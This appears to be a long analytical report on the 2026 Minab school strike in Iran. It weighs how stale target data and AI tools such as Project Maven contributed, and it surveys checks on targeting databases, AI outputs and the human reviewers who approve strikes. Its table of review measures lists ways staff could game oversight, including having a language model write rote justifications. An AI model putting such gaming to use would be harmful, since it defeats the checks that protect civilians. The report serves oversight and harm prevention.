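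The last two rows are the best evidence. The prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 after investigations, including DNA tests because many bodies were unrecognisable. The revised figure consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iran's government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda and had no obvious reason to reduce the number. Airwars then spent months looking for independent evidence of each victim and identified 157 people by name. It puts the upper end of its range at 168.

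CNN's figure of 168 children and 14 adults is probably a mix-up, since 168 was the earlier total for everyone killed. Boys had classes on the ground floor of Shajareh Tayyebeh and girls on the floor above, so the common description of it as a girls' school is also misleading. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### Did AI contribute?

AI came under suspicion almost immediately. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was used in Maven, and Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had praised AI tools for turning hours or days of work into seconds. On 13 March, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack. But two days earlier, officials had told The New York Times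 that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data software were to blame, and that the cause was more likely a common human error.

Albergotti made the fullest case for this view a week later, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that analysts had listed long before. The analysts had missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because it can go through far more material than people.

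People have also made this mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and mistakenly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the target. The strike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Crootof (2026) groups Minab with more recent American strikes, including one in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

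Accounts differ on what the software did in Iran. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance, and that Claude helped speed up the campaign. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up target lists. The accounts may be compatible, because software can retrieve a site from a database and move it up a list without having added it to the database, and Claude is only one component of Maven. Neither account establishes whether the software suggested the school. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

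Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry brought AI back into the explanation. As Erfan summarises it, investigators found that old intelligence, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed. With Maven, building and vetting lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) describes a further Bloomberg report, in October, which again included overreliance on AI among the findings. Erfan and Crust News both relay one outlet's reporting from anonymous officials, so the October account adds little independent support. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than the article itself.

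Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company still added functions to Maven for finding such inconsistencies.

Separating the origin of the error from the failure to catch it reconciles most of this. AI almost certainly did not create the false label. The entry was accurate when the building belonged to the base, and Project Maven began only in 2017, after the fence had gone up. But AI may have made it less likely that anyone would notice the error. If the software let staff finish in minutes what had taken hours, they had less opportunity to look closely at any one site. If they also believed that Maven would warn them about bad intelligence, they could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. This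 would be a form of automation bias, although the term usually describes trust in what a machine displays, and it could happen even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir had designed it.

A warning from Maven might not have stopped the strike. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old, and they might have bypassed Maven's too. Much would depend on the warning's content. Commanders could easily dismiss an alert that an entry is old as routine, because it may apply to hundreds of targets, but they would find it much harder to ignore an alert that there seems to be a playground at the aimpoint.

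The evidence that stale data caused the strike is therefore strong. AI may plausibly also have weakened the last checks, but the public evidence for that is thin. Publishing the inquiry could resolve some of the uncertainty, particularly if it includes a record of what Maven displayed about the site and who looked at it.

### What the military did afterwards

Staff completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. An American official said that a separate inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that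 the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed.

The same source suggested a political reason, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The allegation about motive is anonymous, and the official explanation may also be true.

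Whatever its reason, the delay mattered because American forces were still attacking Iran, and the officers planning those attacks could have used what investigators had learned to avoid similar mistakes. Investigators interviewed the service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see what they had said. One of CNN's sources said that officials had known within days how the mistake happened. Officials could have warned planners, without waiting for a finding of guilt, that some entries were years out of date and that corrections might be in another system.

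The investigating general submitted the findings in April, and Central Command kept them under review. In May, Cooper told senators there was one active civilian casualty investigation for 13,629 munitions. By then, the strikes had killed at least 2,362 civilians, according to official figures cited by Amnesty International USA. Even if that death toll is much too high, it is hard to believe that only one incident deserved an investigation.

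US officials' public statements moved away from admitting responsibility. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report. Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that "mistakes are made", but by the summer he was again saying "I don't think it was us". After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The 25 senators set a deadline of 20 July for the Minab findings and a plan to prevent a recurrence. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest.

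In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and concluded that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. If a court took up the case, the reported warnings would matter more than the analyst's note, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk. The warnings reportedly reached senior officers, but there is no sign that the commanders knew about the note.

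The table lists each failure with a check that could have caught it. The last row concerns later strikes, because by then nothing could help the people in the school.

| Failure | Check that could have caught it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as part of the base | Compare each entry with a recent image before listing it for attack | Strong. Satellite images show the fence, separate entrances and play area years before the strike |
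| The analyst's note of 2019 did not reach the database | Link the two systems, or require someone to answer each note | Fairly strong. Several outlets report the note, but its full text is not public |
| Later reviews left the label unchanged | Require reviewers to use new evidence and record its date | Moderate. The senators cite press reports, and what the reviewers saw is unknown |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Keep a target off the strike list until someone has re-vetted it | Moderate. Three anonymous sources told CNN about the warnings, and two gave the motive |
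| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Have a specialist search maps and public listings as well as the no-strike list | Second-hand for the missing review. The school's public listing suggests that a search would have worked |
| Maven raised no flag | Have software compare entries with newer images and other databases | Second-hand. No published test shows whether Maven could have detected this error |
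| Central Command restricted what investigators had learned | Send the suspected cause to everyone planning strikes within days | Moderate. Cohen cites anonymous sources, and the effect on later strikes is unknown |

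## Checking target data and AI outputs before a strike

Staff who approve a strike see a label such as "naval facility" or "missile launcher", but they can't tell from the label alone how old the evidence is or how often the software gets such labels wrong. Automatic checks can supply part of this information before anyone decides. Some examine the target database, where the error behind the Minab school strike had remained for about ten years. Others examine an AI model's output, such as a box around a vehicle in a drone image.

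| Check | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Date of the latest evidence about a site | The evidence must be newer than a set limit | The target leaves the strike list until someone looks again | A recent review date conceals old evidence |
| List and map matching | The aimpoint and the positions of protected places | Search everything within a set distance | Protected places at or near the aimpoint | Nobody has listed the place |
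| Source conflict | Descriptions of the site from separate systems | The descriptions must agree | Both versions, with dates, go to an analyst | The systems have no link, or one copied the other |
| Confidence threshold | The model's score for its label | The score must reach a minimum | A label, or "unknown" | The model is confident and wrong |
| Unfamiliar input | A new image and a summary of the training images | The new image must resemble the training images | A warning that the label is unreliable | A new kind of object looks like a familiar one |
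| Drift alarm | Recent outputs that people have verified | The error rate must stay near the tested rate | An order to retest or suspend the model | Staff verify too few outputs |
| Emblem recognition | Imagery of the site | Look for protective signs | A hold on the attack | The place displays no sign |

A check can either show a warning on the screen or hold the target, which means keeping it off the strike list until a named person clears it. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so the most serious alarms should be holds. But holds take time to clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, on the 2015 campaign in Syria. Planners told him that approval could take more than 45 days because some targets required complete certainty that no civilians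 would be harmed. If a military wants its commanders to tolerate holds, it has to make holds quick to clear.

### The age of a record

The simplest check compares the date of the evidence about a site with a limit, such as one year.

*Illustration 1.* Suppose a database holds 1,000 target records, all of them correct at the start, and 1% of the sites change use each year. If nobody reviews the records for *t* years, the expected number of wrong ones is

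1,000 × (1 − 0.99^*t*)

After one year, 10 records are wrong. After seven years, the reported age of the imagery used for Minab, about 68 are wrong. The Decoder cites a finding that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. After 20 years, the formula gives 182 wrong records.

The 1% annual rate is an assumption. At 3% a year, 192 records would be wrong after seven years, and the rate probably rises in wartime, when displaced families move into empty buildings. Many of the wrong records would not endanger civilians, such as a record of a barracks that is now a ruin. The illustration also assumes that sites never change back.

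Regular review takes relatively little work. At ten minutes per record, reviewing 10,000 records once a year takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Difficult sites would take longer, and there must be enough people available to do the reviews. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

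The rule has to use the date of the newest image or report that someone used to establish what the building is for. Copying an old description into a new folder must not reset that date. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times after 2019 without changing its label, so the site would have passed a check based on the date of the last review.

A single limit on the age of intelligence will not suit every site, because a rented house can change hands in a week but a runway is likely to remain one for decades. A one-year limit would have allowed the newer intelligence on the supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, which was 10 months old. Shorter limits make most sense for buildings that civilians could easily start using, particularly on the edge of a base or in a town that has received refugees.

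### No-strike lists and public maps

Matching a target record's coordinates against other data can show what is at the site, whereas an age limit shows only that the record might be wrong. In 2025, before the Iran war, Palantir's engineers demonstrated a tool for this called the Collateral Concern Check. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings. The search always covers the US military's global no-strike list, and the unit can add other datasets.

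The unit also chooses the radius and how many times to run the search during the targeting process. Palantir advertises its related product, Target Workbench, as permitting "maximal allowed customization". Units need some flexibility because a large bomb endangers people farther away than a small missile does, but a hurried unit can also weaken the check by shrinking the circle. A radius of 100 metres covers about 3 hectares, and 500 metres covers about 79. In a dense city the larger circle will nearly always contain something protected, so staff will be tempted to reduce it. A higher command could prevent this by setting a minimum radius for each weapon and requiring a reason for any exception.

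When software searches for protected places near a target, the most dangerous result is an empty one, because it can mean either that there are none or that nobody has entered them in the lists. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which relays an older Bloomberg report. A school missing from the lists has no outline, so it can look the same on the map as a real depot. The display should therefore show which lists the software searched and when they were last updated for the target's district.

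Palantir's engineers acknowledged that the no-strike list can be out of date. They proposed supplementing it with phone-location data, recent photographs from social media and reports from aid organisations. AI tools can search this material for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects each finding before it is used in the check. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, mentioned that the Minab school had its own website and social media posts, which such a search could have found. Some targeting experts have since suggested automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

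This would be one of the cheapest improvements available. Typing a target list into a public website would reveal it, so a military would have to download the maps in advance and give the copy its own age limit. An enemy could register a missile depot as a kindergarten, which is one reason a mismatch should trigger a hold and a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

Public data is least complete where people are improvising to survive. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, points out that datasets in war zones often miss makeshift repairs and the informal routes by which aid arrives. A model that relies on this data can then leave out serious harm. The data can also miss a school that has moved into a basement or a clinic in somebody's house. Phone data can help find some of these places, but it fails when the network is down, and young children may not carry phones.

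### When sources disagree

The analyst who noticed the school in Minab in 2019 recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the target database. A conflict check is meant to find such notes. Software collects each system's description of a site, converts the descriptions into common categories (military, civilian, mixed, unknown), and puts the target on hold if the categories differ. An analyst should then see the conflicting descriptions, with the date and original evidence for each.

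When records about a target conflict, the software should not choose between them by majority. If three databases describe a site as a naval facility and one note describes it as a school, all three database entries may come from a single report written before the school opened. A recent direct observation deserves more weight than any number of copies of an older report. Software can help by tracing each entry to the image or report it came from and counting entries with the same origin once.

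A conflict check can compare only the records it can read, so the military would first have to link its separate databases. The linked databases will also contain trivial conflicts, such as two spellings of a place name, or coordinates for the same building that mark its gate in one database and the middle of its roof in another. If these set off hundreds of alarms, reviewers may start clearing alarms without reading them. It would be sensible to start with conflicts about what a building is used for and leave spelling differences until later.

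### What changed in Maven after Minab

Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

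This account comes essentially from the vendor and its customer. It doesn't include a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the rule for what counts as an inconsistency. The functions are suited to an error like the one at Minab, but whether they work is unknown.

Pentagon officials acknowledge that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building, an analyst may agree that it is a school and drop it from that day's list. But the next planner who uses the central record will still find the old label unless someone corrects it. That would repeat the 2019 failure despite the better software. Each flag an analyst confirms should open a correction request with a named owner and a deadline, and the site should remain on hold everywhere until the owner closes the request.

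The military could test the new functions without waiting for another mistake. Testers could take 100 buildings that they have confirmed changed use, restore the old labels in a copy of the database, and count how many Maven flags. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a system that misses 3% of such errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 100. Testers would also need to include several hundred correct records, because a system that flags every record would also catch all 100 errors.

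### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a detector is right 97% of the time on civilian buildings, its reliability depends on how many of the buildings it examines are military.

*Illustration 2.* Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military. A detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the military buildings, or 190. Its specificity is 97%, meaning that it wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 civilian buildings, or 294. Only 190 of its 484 flags, or 39%, are correct.

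That share is the detector's precision:

precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

Written in terms of the detector's properties, with *p* for the share of buildings that are military, it becomes

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If 20% of the buildings were military, as might happen inside a garrison, the same detector's precision would rise to 89%. If only 0.2% were, it would fall to 6%. A developer who tests the detector on pictures in which half the buildings are military will report a precision of 97%, which is accurate for the test set but would badly mislead anyone using the detector in the town.

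Low precision is far less worrying when software is checking a target list for errors. Take the 1,000 records from the first illustration, 68 of them wrong, and suppose a change detector catches 90% of the wrong records and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones. It flags about 61 wrong records and 93 correct ones, so precision is again close to 40%. If an analyst needs perhaps ten minutes to check each flag, clearing all 154 would take about 26 hours and could prevent up to 61 misdirected strikes. A poor detector can therefore be useful for choosing which records people recheck, even though a much better one may be unfit to choose targets.

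Seven wrong records would still get through. Probably many more would if staff run the comparison only when something already looks odd, which is the usual practice Albergotti described.

### Confidence and abstention

Recognition models usually attach a score between 0 and 1 to each label. Staff can set a threshold, say 0.9, below which the software displays "unknown" and passes the image to a person. A higher threshold gives fewer false flags but misses more real targets. In the town above, it might lower sensitivity to 80% and raise specificity to 99.5%. The detector would then flag 160 military buildings and 49 civilian ones, and precision would rise to 77%.

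A threshold is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. To measure this, testers sort outputs into bands by score. In each band they take the difference between the average score and the share of correct labels, and then average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

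*n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in a band and *N* is the total. If a band's average score is 0.95 but only 70% of its labels are correct, the gap is 0.25, and anyone relying on a 0.9 threshold would be trusting labels that are wrong 30% of the time.

Developers can correct such gaps by adjusting the scores on a set of test images, but the correction may not hold for different images. Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration generally worsened as test data moved further from training data, including for models whose scores had been adjusted on familiar data. Combinations of several separately trained models stayed better calibrated. Units should therefore measure calibration on images from the area where they are fighting.

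Language models also need a way to abstain, since staff use them to summarise target folders and answer questions about the contents. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it made about two-thirds fewer errors with nearly as many correct answers. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the first model ahead, so buyers should ask for the error rate as well.

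Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*. The questions included some that had no known answer, rested on false premises or depended on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at recognising when to decline to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Developers have since replaced these models, and the test used general-knowledge questions rather than target folders. But a question that depends on outdated information is close to the problem at Minab, and a unit could easily build its own version of the test from old target folders.

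A confidence score does not protect against outdated records. A model can accurately summarise a folder from 2012 and justifiably assign the summary a high score, even if the information in the folder is out of date.

### Unfamiliar images and drift

A model trained on tanks, trucks and launchers may label a combine harvester as one of them with a high score, because it has no category for harvesters. Separate checks can catch some of these errors. One check uses software to convert each image into a list of numbers that represent its visual features, then measures how far a new image is from the nearest training examples. If the distance is too great, the software marks the label as unreliable. Another check runs several models on the same image and flags the label if they disagree.

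Both methods work best on obviously strange images. They are weaker on an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a familiar one, which is often the dangerous case. A school in a former barracks still has the outline of a barracks, so neither method is likely to flag it.

How much accuracy falls on the battlefield is mostly secret, and Bateman and Manson (2026) made the same complaint about secrecy in the war in Iran. Manson reported some of the few public figures for Maven in Bloomberg in 2024. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow. The models have changed since, so these figures may not reflect Maven's current accuracy, but they show how much weather can matter.

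Civilian research on satellite images supports this. *REOBench* (Li et al., 2025) tested models on six tasks using images degraded in twelve ways, including noise, blur, haze and cloud. Performance fell by less than 1% in some cases and more than 20% in others, depending on the task, the model and the type of degradation. An average across all degraded images would therefore be of little use to a unit that mostly deals with haze.

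Accuracy also varies by place and time. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) included a task of classifying buildings and land use in satellite images, with schools, hospitals and military facilities among the 62 categories. A standard model trained on images from before 2013 classified about 53% of images from 2016 onwards correctly, but only about 32% of those from Africa, the region where it did worst. Newer models do better, but a model can still fail in one region without this showing in its overall accuracy.

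In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that almost no dataset could cover every aspect of a battlefield, and that testing must continue after deployment and through software updates. They also describe how operators experimented with Project Maven's video analysis until they were using it for targeting, a change that no accuracy test would reveal. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new legal review.

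Drift alarms are meant to catch a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose a model made errors on 5% of images in testing. Each week staff take 100 of its recent outputs, establish the right answers independently, and raise the alarm if they find ten or more errors. If the model is still as accurate as it was in testing, they will get a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If its error rate has doubled to 10%, the alarm will go off in about 55% of weeks, so a sample this small reliably catches only larger losses of accuracy. Checking 400 outputs and raising the alarm at 30 or more errors would catch the doubling in about 96% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

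The hardest part of checking a model's accuracy is establishing the right answers, since staff may never visit the place where the model detected a launcher. Some signals are easier to track, such as average confidence or how often analysts reject a label. These also change when the enemy retreats or a new shift comes on duty, so a change is better treated as a reason to check a larger sample of images than as evidence of drift. The sample also has to include images in which the model detected nothing, or staff won't learn what it misses.

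Staff need to agree in advance on what they will do when an alarm is raised. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the Red Cross recommends retesting or suspending an AI system when its reliability is in doubt. A unit could suspend the model only for the affected type of target or region, which would be an easier decision to make during a campaign. Weapons that select their own targets are a harder problem because their limits must be set before launch.

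### Protected emblems

Some protected places carry signs that software could learn to recognise. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical units, a blue and white shield marks cultural property, and three orange circles mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed in 2018 that weapons should at least recognise such symbols and avoid attacking what they mark, an idea they called "minimally-just AI".

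A medical emblem can help identify a protected site only if it is visible in the sensor's images. A red cross five metres wide is about 17 pixels wide in a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, but fewer than two at a resolution of three metres. Infrared cameras show heat instead of colour, so a cross in ordinary red and white paint can be invisible to them. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends a black primer under the red paint for this reason. American investigators of the Kunduz strike noted that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

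Many protected places display no emblem. Schools have no equivalent of the red cross, so even a perfect emblem detector would not have helped at Minab. Hospitals sometimes leave the emblem off for fear of attracting attack. Software should therefore treat a visible emblem as grounds for a hold, but a missing emblem should not count as evidence either way. Fighters may misuse the emblem, and the person who reviews the hold should judge whether they have. Mistakenly holding an attack on a depot does far less harm than mistakenly hitting a hospital, so the detector can use a low confidence threshold.

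### Checks that share a source

Several checks in a row look like strong protection. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If both checks use the same outdated image, the last term may be close to 100%, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. In the town of 10,000 buildings, a second detector with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would reduce the 294 false flags to about 9 and keep about 181 of the 190 correct ones. Precision would rise from 39% to 95%. A second detector that made the same errors as the first would remove none of the 294 false flags, and staff would see two systems agreeing on each one.

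George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that before the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, several intelligence and military databases all listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Reviewers searched these databases for protected buildings near the target, but because they all contained the same error, searching more than one did not reveal it.

Maven combines data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications, as Klare describes. Sensors that work differently can correct one another, since a radar return and a photograph are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time. However, neither can establish what a building is used for. If analysts interpret both using the same database entry, an error in that entry can make both interpretations wrong, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

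Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. With fewer separate systems, notes are less likely to be left where nobody looks, and one correction can reach everybody. But one bad map layer or faulty update can also reach all of the more than 100,000 users whom Harper reported. Staff on the old systems might have noticed such an error because two systems showed different data.

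Designers can reduce this risk by listing the source and age of the data used in each check. If the age limit, the no-strike search and the image comparison all rely on the same entry or photograph, they amount to one check. At least one check on each planned target should use evidence that was not used to nominate it, such as a new commercial satellite image that an analyst examines before seeing the label.

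## Monitoring the people who approve strikes

Most automatic checks leave a person to decide whether a mismatch on the screen comes from a hidden school or a spelling mistake, and a person also approves the strike. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, notes that people often regard errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them. That presumption is false if reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen, but the record will still show an officer's name, a time and an approval, as it would after a careful review. Monitors therefore need to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, as well as how many the software makes.

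Reviewers can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs. It includes errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a mislabelled building, and errors of omission, such as not checking a building because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software's outputs despite good evidence that they are reliable.

### Experiments on automation bias

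*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on national-security decisions. In it, 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

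Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, changing an answer is not automation bias if the advice was right, so these differences mainly show who listens to an AI. People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice, about 18% of the time if they had got every practice round right and over 25% if they had got none right.

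Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

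Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials they report is close to the expected total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant and there was nothing to change. The difference between cadets and the public is more reliable, although the experiment cannot show that military training caused it. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, whereas relying on the lack of a Maven warning, as staff may have done at Minab, is an error of omission.

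People deferred far more in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of places, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for 0.65 seconds per picture. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its advice, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

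| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. These participants also could not look at the marked pictures again, whereas the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide. This may explain much of the difference in results. If so, reviewers who see only a label and a score are more likely to defer than reviewers who can open the original image.

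By contrast, an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found no evidence of automation bias. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system and asked participants to decide on strikes, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

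This is the most realistic of the four experiments, and it is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust software more than human analysts. But it only compares trust in the two, and reviewers may scrutinise both too little. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the habits that form over weeks of approving targets that almost always look fine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

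### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on it in April 2024, citing multiple Israeli intelligence sources, according to Fortune (2024). Early in the war, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or examining the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. Officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

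If that rate is right, the system would have marked about 100 of every 1,000 approved targets in error. Confirming that the target is male would catch only the errors in which the person was a woman or girl.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that Lavender and a related system, the Gospel, autonomously select targets or that the military uses them in ways inconsistent with international law.

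These denials leave the main question open. An independent examination required by a directive can still last only 20 seconds in practice, and +972's sources had described people approving the targets, not a system acting alone. Neither statement gives review times or rejection rates. But the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person's description of their own work, which is weak evidence about a whole army.

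Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. But The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

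The two explanations call for different remedies. If reviewers were rushing, they needed more time or fewer targets. If commanders had knowingly accepted low confidence, a diligent reviewer who followed the rules would have approved strikes on many of the same people. Monitors should therefore record the confidence threshold commanders set as well as what reviewers did. The IDF could settle much of the argument by publishing its review times, rejection rates and thresholds.

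### Vincennes and the danger of rejecting correct data

Encouraging reviewers to overrule the software more often would not necessarily protect civilians. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing.

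Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. "Rejected" may make the error sound too deliberate. The crew had correct data that could have saved the passengers, but crew members seem to have misread it because of what they expected to see.

American Patriot missile crews made the opposite error in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in which the Patriot's automated tracking and identification failed and the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. Three people died in total. More scepticism towards the system might have saved them, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. Monitors therefore have to measure whether reviewers are right, because how much reviewers trust the software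 is a poor indicator of that.

### Five measures of review

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead | How staff can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per target | Many approvals within seconds | A quick decision may follow days of study | Leave the file open before approving it |
| Share of recommendations rejected | A share far below the software's known error rate | Reviewers may be rejecting the wrong targets | Reject unimportant targets to meet a quota |
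| Reasons recorded | The same wording for many targets | A good reason may be an afterthought | Paste an old reason, or have a language model write one |
| Agreement between independent reviewers | Little more agreement than chance would produce | Both may rely on the same outdated record | Confer before answering |
| Planted false targets caught | Reviewers miss many of them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Warn colleagues that a test is under way |

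The average time spent per target can hide hurried approvals. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 targets and 141 minutes on each of another 100, they average 14.4 minutes per target. Monitors should count the approvals made in less than a minimum time and check whether the reviewer opened the original image.

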